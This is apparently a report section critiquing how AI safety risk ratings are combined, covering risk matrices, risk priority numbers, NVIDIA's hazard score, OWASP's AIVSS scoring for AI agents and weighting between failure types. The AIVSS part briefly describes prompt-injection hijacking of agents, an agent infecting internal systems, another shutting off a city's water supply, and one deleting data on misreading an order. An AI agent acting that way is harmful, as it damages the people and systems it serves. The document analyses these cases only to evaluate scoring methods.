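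Comparing models by their median or worst rating also requires assuming that a 3 for bias is as bad as a 3 for hijacking. If different teams set the two scales independently, either team could relabel its own. Changing only the hijacking levels to 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 makes A's worst rating 1.4 and B's 2, so A now wins on that comparison too. With independently set scales, a model can be securely ranked as safer than another only if it is at least as good on every failure type and better on at least one. A third model rated 1, 1, 3, 1 would beat both A and B in this way. But this rule cannot rank A against B, and buyers will often face such pairs.

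### Risk matrices

Organisations also multiply ratings, usually likelihood by severity, to decide which hazard to deal with first. They commonly use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood levels along one side and severity levels along the other. Each cell has a colour, typically green, yellow or red, and often a score.

Multiplying ordinal ratings is no safer than averaging them, because renumbering the levels can reverse which hazard scores higher. On scales from 1 to 5, a hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a hazard with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. If the same five levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the first hazard scores 16 and the second scores 8.

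Even the direction of the numbering can change how risks rank. If 5 is the worst level, a rare catastrophe with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a middling hazard rated 3 on both scores 9, so the middling hazard ranks first. Some organisations use 1 for the worst level instead. The catastrophe then has likelihood 5 and severity 1, and the scores are still 5 and 9, but a low score now means a high risk, so the catastrophe ranks first. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a survey by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 oil-industry papers, five of which numbered this way.

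Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, criticises a US Army matrix that numbers likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4 and weights them 0.4 and 0.6, with no reason given for the numbers or the weights. Wall describes the weighted numbers as multiplied together, but the scores in the cells are sums. The worst cell, for example, is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4, or 4.4. If the weighted numbers were multiplied, the weights would not affect the ranking, because every cell would contain the same factor of 0.24. Adding and multiplying can also rank events differently. Adding the weighted numbers puts an almost certain but negligible event (2.6) above a likely and marginal one (2.4), while multiplying the unweighted numbers puts it below (5 against 6).

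These examples show only that different labels give different orders. When the true quantities are known, we can check whether a matrix gets the order wrong. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares two fuel leaks, one of an ounce five times an hour and the other of ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first is rated negligible in severity, which makes it a medium risk, and the second is rated marginal or critical, which makes it a high risk. But the first leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the second.

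The leak example comes from the risk analyst Tony Cox, whose 2008 paper "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" is the standard critique. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains its central result. Cox takes likelihood and severity to be real quantities between 0 and 1, defines risk as one times the other, and asks for three things:

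1. Every risk in a red cell should be greater than every risk in a green cell.
2. A small increase in likelihood and severity should not turn a green risk red without passing through another colour.
3. Equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the red and green ends, since no grid can manage this everywhere.

The first condition alone means that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Combinations with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher likelihood makes up for a lower severity. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a curve through the middle of a shared edge would leave some larger risks in the green cell and some smaller ones in the red cell. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions.

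| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

Even this matrix misranks some hazards. If the three bands are equally wide, a hazard with likelihood 0.33 and the maximum severity of 1 is green, although its risk is 0.33. A hazard at 0.34 on both scales is yellow, although its risk is only 0.12. Cox's conditions guarantee that red hazards have a higher risk than green ones, but they guarantee nothing about yellow ones. This is a problem for anyone worried about rare but very serious failures, because every hazard in the lowest likelihood band is green, however severe it is.

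A risk matrix can also do worse than chance. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes an example from Cox in which a two-by-two matrix rates a hazard as low risk if its frequency and severity are both low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. In the example, frequency = 0.75 − severity, and "high" begins at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium, and its true risk (frequency × severity) is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, but its true risk is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so a manager who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

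The exact line is contrived, but a negative correlation between frequency and severity is common because, as Vatanpour and colleagues point out, organisations work hard to make their most serious hazards rare. To test the effect in practice, they rated twelve transfusion-transmitted infections using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still put the infections in a sensible order. Epstein-Barr virus, with a calculated risk of 90, was rated medium, and the largest risk in the low category was 3.

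The researchers found the reversal only after generating four extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. The test was small, and the severity values were the researchers' own judgements, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. The test also confirmed another of Cox's complaints, that a matrix lumps together very different risks, as the low category covered a thousandfold range.

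### Risk priority numbers

Engineers who use *failure mode and effects analysis* list the ways a part or process could fail and rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect in advance. Traditionally, they multiply the three ratings to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000 and address the failures with the highest numbers first. The detection rating brings this method closer to what AI evaluators need than a plain risk matrix, since a hijacked assistant that hides its actions is worse than one whose user notices at once.

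Failure mode and effects analysis has attracted the same criticism as risk matrices. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* objects that multiplying the ratings breaks the rules for ordinal scales. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed", partly for this reason.

*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes the effects of multiplying the three ratings. Only 120 of the 1,000 values can occur, and the largest after 1,000 is 900. Some values, such as 60, can come from 24 different combinations of ratings. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the score if the other two ratings are both 8, but only 1 if they are both 1.

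The gaps are the least serious of these problems, because a scale with gaps can still put failures in the right order. Ties are more serious because very different failures can get the same score. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 3 scores 60, and so does one with severity 2, occurrence 5 and detection 6, though the first could kill somebody and the second might be a rattling door.

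Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, recommends writing the three ratings side by side as a code, with severity first, and sorting by that code. Relabelling the ratings doesn't change the ranking as long as their order stays the same. But a reader of the article asked about codes 799 and 811. Sorting puts 811 first because its severity is 8 instead of 7, even though that failure hardly ever happens and is easy to detect, while the other is close to certain and almost impossible to detect. Multiplying the ratings gives 567 for 799 and 8 for 811, which looks much more sensible. Avoiding arithmetic altogether can therefore produce a worse ranking than doing it improperly.

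The car industry has dropped the risk priority number. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a brochure from the German industry's quality body, explains that a handbook shared with American manufacturers replaces it with a rating called action priority. This is weak evidence that the critics were right about the mathematics, because the brochure's reason for the new handbook is that suppliers had to work with separate German and American rating tables.

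### NVIDIA's hazard score from 1 to 64

Multiplied ratings also appear in AI safety policy. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA scores hazards from 1 to 64, so that engineers can compare different kinds of risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes the document among twelve policies from AI developers, although NVIDIA was not developing frontier models when it wrote it. The score is likelihood × severity × observability, which the document spells out as

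score = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency runs from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". Each of the other four ratings is 0.5, 1 or 2, so each bracket can take six values between 1 and 4. Only 36 different scores are possible, and 23 of them are whole numbers. The document's sample entry, a disinformation hazard, has a score of 49, but no combination of ratings produces 49, and the closest possible score is 48. The entry is part of a template, so the error may never have affected a real assessment.

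A bigger concern is that changing a label can change the order of the hazards. For example, suppose two hazards differ only in severity. The first is permanent but comes on gradually, so it scores 2 + 0.5, or 2.5. The second is intermittent but comes on rapidly, so it scores 1 + 1, or 2. If the middle label is raised from 1 to 1.5, the levels stay in the same order, but the second hazard now scores 1.5 + 1.5, or 3, and ranks above the first.

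The frequency ratings have a similar problem because the table doesn't attach probabilities to them. A hazard with very low probability and the worst rating on everything else scores 1 × 4 × 4, or 16. A hazard with high probability and the middle rating on everything else scores 4 × 2 × 2, also 16. Treating the two hazards as equal makes sense if "high" means about four times as likely as "very low", but if it means a thousand times as likely, the first hazard should rank far lower.

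Severity in this formula also does not depend on how many people are harmed, and better spacing of the levels would not fix this. A sudden, permanent leak gets the maximum severity of 4 whether it exposes one customer's address or a million medical records.

Simkin and colleagues say that the exact size of a score offers little insight and that relative risk is what matters. That caution is reasonable, but it does not address the examples above, which concern relative risk. A stronger defence is that NVIDIA does not use the score to decide who must approve a model. It instead rates the model from 1 to 5 on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy, and takes the highest of the three ratings. A model at level 5 needs approval from an independent committee, whatever its hazards score.

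### When the arithmetic does little harm

Ordinal ratings usually convey something about the distance between levels as well as their order, because people who write a five-level scale usually try to space the levels sensibly. Few would defend a scale on which levels 1 to 4 were all trivial and level 5 was the end of a company. Stevens accepted that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results" and saw no good purpose in banning it. He added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, so their usefulness depends on how unequal the steps are.

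Averaging is fine if each step on the scale adds roughly the same harm. Going from 3 to 5 is then about twice as bad as going from 1 to 2. Because that is well under three times as bad, A has less total harm than B if the four failure types deserve equal weight.

Logarithmic levels, where each level stands for, say, ten times as much as the one before, also permit some arithmetic. If both likelihood and severity use such levels, the sum of the two ratings gives the order of magnitude of the risk. A hazard rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity has a sum of 6, so its risk is about ten times that of a hazard rated 2 and 3, which has a sum of 5. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 and 6, which wrongly ranks the second hazard higher. According to Ciani and colleagues, the 2018 edition of the international standard for failure mode and effects analysis therefore includes a version that adds the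 three ratings, for use when the levels are logarithmic.

Adding ratings works only if each level on every scale is the same multiple of the level below. Even then, each level covers a range of values, so a risk near the top of one combination can exceed a risk near the bottom of the next. With tenfold levels on two scales, the sums must differ by at least two to guarantee the right order. The blood-infection study used mostly tenfold levels, which probably helps explain why its matrix did so well.

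Although logarithmic levels make it safe to add likelihood and severity for one hazard, averaging them across failure types is dangerous, however carefully each scale was built. If the five levels stand for harms of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, model A's harms add up to 10,003 and model B's to 130. A is about 77 times as harmful, yet its average rating is lower, at 2.0 against 2.25.

An evaluator can test for such errors. If the levels have numerical boundaries, the simplest check is to rank the risks by the underlying quantities, or by the midpoints of the bands, and see whether the order changes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands defined by numbers or by words alone, but this check only works with numbers. Another test is to move the boundaries. JPT reports that when Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel did this, the ranking changed with the width of the bands, except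 when higher numbers meant worse consequences. Most of the papers they surveyed give worse consequences higher numbers, so this instability may be less common than the article implies.

When the levels are defined only in words, the evaluator can ask people who know the harms to compare steps directly. For A and B, the evaluator would ask whether going from 3 to 5 on hijacking is more than three times as bad as going from 1 to 2 on the other failure types. If everyone says no, A's lead holds however the levels are labelled. If they disagree, the evaluator cannot rank the two models from the ratings. Such comparisons are hard to make with much current safety policy, since Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies' risk thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

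The best test of ratings would be to compare them with what later happens. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a way to do this for weather warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, using matrices built on forecast probabilities. Forecasters find out within days whether a storm came, but AI evaluators seldom get such regular feedback, particularly on rare, serious failures, where the spacing between rating levels matters most.

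## AIVSS: extending CVSS to AI agents

The CVSS base score for a flaw does not account for how much the affected system can do by itself. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, thinks the score therefore understates the danger when the system is an AI agent. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises the base score according to the agent's powers.

OWASP's earlier general method, the OWASP Risk Rating, was for web applications, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan criticise it for not adapting to changing threats. The latest version of AIVSS is 0.8, which the project's leader announced on 19 March 2026 (Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is meant to help security teams, developers and risk managers decide which problems to fix first, and whether to keep an agent running, limit its features or shut it down.

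OWASP justifies AIVSS mainly by arguing that the deployment can matter more than the flaw. Its example is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary input. The flaw might score 8.0 in a reporting tool that does nothing else, but could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor. This is a good reason to take the agent into account, but it isn't evidence that the AIVSS formula does so sensibly.

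### Ten factors and two multipliers

An assessor rates the agent on ten factors, scoring each 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | It has read-only tools or none | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers |
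| Language | It takes only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts directly drive its plans and tools |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary a lot and guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Logs explain every step | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions |
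| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It takes on other roles or permissions as it runs |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It coordinates with many other agents |
| Self-modification | Its setup never changes | It can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The ten ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. The assessor then picks a *threat multiplier*, which is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. A *mitigation factor* is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The formula is

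AIVSS = [base + (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor.

The part in square brackets starts with the CVSS base score and adds part of the gap between that score and 10. In OWASP's first worked example, an internet-facing agent can use a company's internal code-generation tools. An attacker feeds it malicious instructions, and the agent infects internal systems. The base score is 9.4. The agent scores 1 on eight factors and 0.5 on persistence and self-modification, so the factor sum is 9. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the increase is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.52, which raises the score to 9.9.

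The formula partly double-counts an agent's tools and its contacts with other agents. AIVSS requires version 4.0 of CVSS, which rates damage to other systems separately, and OWASP tells assessors to base that rating on everything the agent can reach through those tools and contacts. The same tools and contacts then raise the factor sum. In the example, the link to internal development tools accounts for the high ratings on damage to other systems and also gives the agent the maximum score for tools.

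### Scores crowd together near 10

The increase is largest for mild flaws, because they have the most room below 10. Suppose the agent in OWASP's example also has a flaw with a base score of 2.1. With the same factor sum and multipliers, its AIVSS score is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.9 × 0.97, which rounds to 9.0. AIVSS narrows the gap between the two flaws from 7.3 points to 0.9 and rates both Critical, whereas CVSS rates one Low and the other Critical.

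For this agent, each flaw's score is 12.7% as far from 10 as its base score was. Any base score of 1.8 or more becomes Critical. The 101 possible scores shrink to 14, from 8.7 to 10.0, which means many more flaws will tie. If an agent has all ten factors in full and attackers are already exploiting its flaws, every flaw scores exactly 10 before mitigation.

OWASP's ten worked examples show the same crowding. By base score, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, but by AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High. With the default multipliers, a factor sum of 7.5 raises even a base score of 0 to 7.3, which is High. Seven of the ten examples have a factor sum of at least 7.5, so they would have been rated High or Critical whatever their base scores.

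When the factors, multiplier and mitigation are fixed for a deployment, AIVSS also ranks its flaws in the same order as CVSS, except that it can give the same score to flaws that CVSS scores differently.

The order can change when the inputs differ from flaw to flaw. A flaw with a base score of 5.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 9 scores 9.4, while one with a base score of 8.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 4 scores only 8.8. OWASP wants this kind of reversal because the first agent could do far more with its flaw. Only one of the 45 pairs in OWASP's own examples swaps places, though OWASP writes that the method can "significantly reshuffle the rank order". In that pair, a failure that cascades through several agents rises from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtakes an impersonation attack that rises from 7.4 to 9.3.

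OWASP intends assessors to rate the factors separately for each flaw, so reversals are also possible within one agent. But the definitions in the table mostly describe the agent, whose memory and tools stay the same from one flaw to the next. In the examples, the ratings sometimes describe the flaw and sometimes the agent. An agent that loads a compromised software library gets 0 for language because language plays no part in the attack, although the factor is defined by whether language drives the agent. Two careful assessors could easily rate this factor differently.

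The threat multiplier also behaves oddly. It applies only to the points added to the base score, so evidence about attacks changes the final score most for mild flaws. With a factor sum of 9, moving from a theoretical attack to a demonstrated one raises the final score from 5.7 to 9.0 when the base is 2.1, but only from 9.7 to 9.9 when the base is 9.4. Moving from a demonstration to real attacks can never add more than 0.3 points. OWASP defends this small step on the grounds that attacks on agents are often text, which anyone can reuse, and that AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. That seems a fair reason to treat demonstrations as urgent, but it does not explain why evidence about attacks should affect the score less when the flaw is severe.

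### Mitigation decides the band

Strong mitigation multiplies the whole score by 0.67, so no flaw can score above 6.7, which is rated Medium. With partial mitigation the limit is 8.3, so no flaw can be rated Critical. The next table uses a factor sum of 9 and a threat multiplier of 0.97.

| CVSS base score | No or weak mitigation | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7, High | 7.2, High | 5.8, Medium |
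| 2.1 | 9.0, Critical | 7.5, High | 6.0, Medium |
| 9.4 | 9.9, Critical | 8.2, High | 6.6, Medium |

In such an agent, the severity of the flaw barely affects the band, and it has no effect once there is any real mitigation.

In one of OWASP's examples, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the supply. The flaw scores 9.2 without mitigation and 6.1 with strong mitigation. The lower score may reflect the risk correctly, because good safeguards make the shutdown less likely. But if the safeguards fail, the city still loses its water, and a reader who sees "Medium" can't tell this flaw from a minor one with no safeguards. OWASP also describes the CVSS score as a floor that the agent's powers add to, yet strong mitigation lowers a base score of 9.4 to 6.6.

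OWASP chose 0.67 because it believes that no safeguard can remove all the risk an agent adds. It calls the value provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. This reasoning supports a limit on how far mitigation can lower a score, but OWASP gives no reason why the same number should also cap every well-guarded flaw at Medium. The default is no mitigation, and the definition of strong mitigation is demanding, since the safeguards must be validated and must work under real operating conditions. Even so, a team under pressure to release may overrate its safeguards.

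### Where bias fits

AIVSS handles the other three failure types better than CVSS does alone. CVSS already covered data leakage. AIVSS adds a category for hijacking, "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation". It also covers unauthorised actions, because OWASP's category for tool misuse includes agents that reason badly with no attacker involved, such as one that takes "clear cache" as an order to delete everything. The assessor must still start from a CVSS score, even when there is no attacker.

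None of the ten categories covers bias. OWASP's report template requires one of them for every finding, so an assessor who follows the template cannot record a biased shortlist without mislabelling it.

An assessor could still score the bias, starting from the 0 it gets under CVSS. The AIVSS scoring rules don't exclude a base of 0, and the template explicitly allows it. In a hiring agent with a factor sum of 9, the bias then scores 8.7, which is High. That score comes entirely from the agent's factors, so it would be the same if the gap between ethnic groups were six percentage points, sixty or none. An assessor who instead treats the skewed shortlist as a low loss of integrity could start from 5.3, the base score in OWASP's example of missing logs, and get 9.4.

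OWASP can fairly reply that AIVSS is a security tool and isn't meant to measure discrimination. A base score of 0 should arguably mean there is no vulnerability to score, and the rules could say so in one sentence. But when a company uses AIVSS to decide whether to keep a hiring agent, the scores may leave out the agent's worst problem.

### How OWASP says to read the scores

OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data, so users should not average them across findings. It advises users to go by severity band, treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but acting on the difference between 6.8 (Medium) and 7.2 (High).

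This is sensible advice for most scores, but it works badly when scores crowd near 10. OWASP also tells users to set priorities by AIVSS and not by CVSS. A team whose agent has a factor sum of 9 and weak mitigation will find nearly all its flaws in the Critical band and must treat them as equally urgent, even though their CVSS scores would have separated them. An agent this powerful and this poorly guarded may well be an emergency in itself, but the team could learn that from the ten factor ratings without losing the differences between the flaws.

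The formula also adds up ten ordinal ratings, which OWASP tells users not to do. The guide itself describes the ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 as an ordinal scale. An agent with five factors rated 1 and five rated 0 has a sum of 5, while an agent with nine factors rated 0.5 and one rated 0 has a sum of 4.5. If the middle rating, "limited", were worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, the second agent's sum would be 5.4, higher than the first's. The sum also counts every factor equally, so long-term memory adds as much as the power to act without approval.

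OWASP recommends constraining the agent before patching a flaw if the increase in the flaw's score is larger than its base score. In its example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. Reducing the agent's autonomy or memory is probably good advice, but the score is not independent evidence for it. With the same factor sum of 6.5, the formula raises even a base score of 0 to 6.3, so patching is bound to look nearly useless.

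The scores are also meant to inform release decisions. OWASP suggests that a committee use them, along with its own judgement, to class each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, with more testing and review for the higher classes. It gives no rule for turning many scores into one class. The project is also drafting a decision tree, based on SSVC, for use alongside AIVSS in decisions about individual flaws.

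### What changed from version 0.5

Version 0.5, from 2025, used a simpler rule that averaged the CVSS base score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. OWASP wanted the flaw and the agent to count equally, and preferred a formula that anyone could follow.

The average had a serious defect, because putting a critical flaw inside a powerful agent could make the flaw look less severe. In that version's example of tool misuse, the base score was 9.4 and the factor sum was 8.5, but the final score was 8.7. Version 0.8 fixes this because, before mitigation, the agent's powers can only raise the score.

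The change can also move a flaw up two bands, from Medium to Critical. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used version 0.5 to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. In one threat, an agent reuses a single-use payment authorisation. The base score is 8.9 and the factor sum is 4, so the old formula gives 6.3, or Medium. If several agents can reuse the authorisation at once, the factor sum rises to 5 and the score to 6.7. With the same numbers, the new formula gives 9.3 and 9.4, both Critical. One of the ten factors differs between the versions, so a full rescoring might shift the results slightly, but most of the increase comes from the formula.

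Version 0.5 displayed the CVSS score and the factor sum next to the final score. The main output of version 0.8 is a single number. Its text makes recording the components optional, although its report template requires them. Readers who get only the number can't tell whether a 9.0 reflects a dangerous flaw or a powerful agent.

### Tests of agreement and prediction

Only one study seems to have tested whether different people reach the same AIVSS score, and it used version 0.5. Aviv and colleagues recruited eight raters from universities and industry and gave each one 15 of 25 threats. The raters answered the CVSS questions and rated the ten factors, and the researchers calculated the scores. Pairs of raters put the same threat in the same severity band 92% of the time. The raters matched the researchers' original band in 111 of 120 ratings.

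This is much better than in the CVSS survey by Wunder and colleagues, where 43% of repeat ratings changed. The conditions were easier, though, because the raters first practised on two examples and the questionnaire specified the deployment for each threat. Only 8 of the 48 threats in the full catalogue reached High in any deployment, and when most ratings fall in the same band, people will often agree by chance. A measure that corrects for chance gave 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, but with so few threats the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

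The result is weak evidence about version 0.8. Raters might agree on bands even more often there, because almost every score is High or Critical and they can choose the same band while disagreeing about the agent. In one of OWASP's examples, an insider poisons the database that a public-relations agent reads, and the agent gets the maximum rating for self-modification. Aviv and colleagues reserved that factor for agents that can alter their own code, prompts, settings or policies, so under their rule the rating would probably be 0. That change would lower the score only from 8.9 to 8.4, and both are High.

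Nobody appears to have tested whether flaws with higher AIVSS scores cause more harm. Aviv and colleagues built working attacks for all eight of their High threats, which is good evidence that those threats are real. They did not present attacks on the lower-scoring threats for comparison, and they ran the attacks on their own test system because no complete public deployment of the protocol existed.

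OWASP cites a December 2025 survey as an "external validation signal". The survey asked contributors to rank the ten risk categories by severity, so the respondents were not really external. Their ranking also doesn't match the scores of the worked examples very well. Contributors ranked goal and instruction manipulation near the top, but its example has the lowest score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, but that example has the fifth-highest score. The mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, because each example covers only one scenario and the one for goal manipulation is deliberately mild. In version 0.5, a match would have been even weaker evidence, because OWASP had adjusted the factor scores in its examples to fit a ranking chosen beforehand.

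## Weights: how much of one failure equals another

AIVSS counts each of its ten factors equally, which is itself a choice of weights. Any formula that adds failures together has to settle how much of one equals how much of another, and the weights are the numbers that settle it. Objections to weights often run together three separate questions:

1. Can we compare the two harms at all?
2. Do they share a unit of measurement?
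3. Who may decide how much of one harm equals how much of the other?

A person can be sure that a drought is worse than a late train without a common unit for measuring both. Even with a perfect unit, people would still have to decide whose judgement should count.

### A small lasting bias against one large leak

Suppose a recruitment service's shortlisting rate is one percentage point lower for applicants from one ethnic group than for equally qualified applicants from other groups, and the gap lasts for years. If the group sends in 50,000 applications a year, about 500 of them miss a shortlist because of the bias. A rival service has no such gap, but it once exposes the CVs and home addresses of 200,000 applicants. Many people would find it hard to say which service did more harm.

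A test from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) suggests that the two harms are not equally bad, even if people can't decide which is worse. If the harms were exactly equal, making the leak any worse would make it worse than the bias. But if the leak exposed 201,000 people instead of 200,000, hardly anyone who was undecided before would now feel sure that it was worse than the bias, even though it would be worse than the original leak.

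Philosophers disagree about how two harms compare when neither seems worse and they don't seem equal. Raz calls such harms incommensurable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. Ruth Chang uses that word only for things that lack a common unit, and argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that we can still compare them and that they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome's *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) treats "worse than" as a vague term like "bald", so for medium-sized leaks there may be no fact about which harm is worse. A simpler explanation is that people don't know enough about what happened to the 200,000 applicants or the 500. If so, one harm may be worse after all, and more research could reveal which.

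Bias and leakage can be compared in at least some cases. Leaking one applicant's phone number is clearly less bad than rejecting every applicant from an ethnic group. Chang gives a similar example from the arts, where a great composer is clearly more creative than a terrible painter even though music and painting are very different. Comparison is difficult only in less extreme cases.

A composite score requires an exact size of leak that equals a one-point gap, not just a comparison at the extremes. The philosophical accounts give little reason to expect that such a size exists. A range is easier to defend. Suppose everyone agrees that a leak affecting fewer than 20,000 people is less bad than the bias and one affecting more than 2 million is worse. An evaluator can then compute the ranking at both ends of the range. If this is the only rate in doubt and a weighted sum puts the same model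 ahead at both ends, that model is ahead everywhere in between. If the order changes, the agreed judgements don't settle which model ranks higher.

Money is the usual candidate for a common unit, but using it leaves open who decides how much each failure costs. The bias harms applicants from one group, the leak harms applicants of all kinds, and the company that buys the software is not directly harmed by either. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, propose that weights should be explicit enough for public scrutiny, be set with their trade-offs in mind, and respect people's preferences. These are good principles, but the last is hard to apply when the people affected have different interests. In a vote among all applicants, those unaffected by the bias could outnumber those it harms, and they might reasonably care more about leaks.

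### The weight at which A and B change places

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes the ratio of two weights in a weighted average as the rate at which one component can substitute for another. The scoring rule for agent skills, for example, gives a weight of 2 to misleading instructions and 1.5 to sensitive data. One extra point on instructions therefore affects a skill's score as much as 1.33 extra points on data.

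Models A and B show how much can depend on one such rate. Model A has a rating of 5 for hijacking and 1 for everything else, while model B has a 3 for hijacking and 2 for everything else. Let hijacking have weight *w*, and let the other three failure types share the remaining 1 − *w* equally. The averages are

A = 5*w* + 1 × (1 − *w*) = 1 + 4*w*

B = 3*w* + 2 × (1 − *w*) = 2 + *w*.

A has the lower, and so better, average only if 1 + 4*w* is less than 2 + *w*, or *w* is below one third.

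| Weight on hijacking | Model A | Model B | Better average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (all four equal) | 2.00 | 2.25 | A |
| 0.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | Tie |
| 0.40 | 2.60 | 2.40 | B |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 | B |

When hijacking has a weight of one third, each of the other failure types has a weight of two ninths, so one level of hijacking counts as much as 1.5 levels of any other failure. A buyer can therefore choose between these models without an exact weight, by deciding whether one level of hijacking is more or less serious than 1.5 levels of bias, leakage or unauthorised action. It is probably more serious for the email assistant and less serious for the model that only summarises a firm's own archive. This assumes the current spacing of the rating levels, and changing the numbers assigned to the levels would move the tipping point.

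### When a weighted sum can match what somebody wants

A buyer might accept every exchange rate between failures and still have preferences that no weighted sum can reproduce. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, is the standard account of when a weighted sum can represent preferences.

When the outcomes are certain, the main condition is *preferential independence*, which requires that a buyer's choice between products not depend on the ratings they share. For example, suppose products P and Q have the same ratings for hijacking and unauthorised action, but P has a 3 for bias and a 2 for leakage, while Q has a 2 for bias and a 3 for leakage. In a weighted sum, the shared ratings add the same amount to both totals, so a buyer who prefers Q when both products have a hijacking rating of 1 must also prefer Q when both have a 5.

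A sensible buyer could break this rule by making choices that no fixed weights can reproduce. The buyer may worry more about bias and choose Q when attackers can't get in, but switch to P when attackers can easily take control of either product, because a product's tendency to reveal private data is then much more dangerous.

If there are three or more failure types and this independence holds for every group of them, some additive score ranks the outcomes exactly as the buyer does, given a few technical assumptions such as continuity. That score may convert each rating before adding it, so that going from 4 to 5 counts for more than going from 1 to 2. Using a plain average of the ratings also means assuming that all the steps are equal.

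When outcomes are uncertain, an additive score needs a stronger condition, *additive independence*, under which only the probability of each failure matters, not which failures happen together. Suppose a hospital must choose between two systems. With the first, it has a 50% chance of suffering both a hijacking and a leak, and otherwise suffers neither. With the second, it always suffers exactly one of them, and each is equally likely. Each failure has a 50% chance under either system, so an additive score rates the systems as equal. But a hospital that can cope with one incident at a time and not with two would prefer the second.

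Most AI test results are rates, so evaluators who combine them are usually comparing risks, and this stronger condition applies. A slight violation may do no harm, because a sum can still give the right order when the failures hardly interact. For failures that do interact, Keeney and Raiffa also provide a formula with an interaction term, but to use it the buyer must also judge how much worse two failures are together.

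### A weight needs a range

Whether hijacking matters more than bias depends on how much of each is being compared, though people setting weights often ask the question without giving amounts. Eliminating a 50% attack success rate may matter more than closing a one-point gap in shortlisting, but closing a 30-point gap may matter more than cutting attack success from 2% to 1%.

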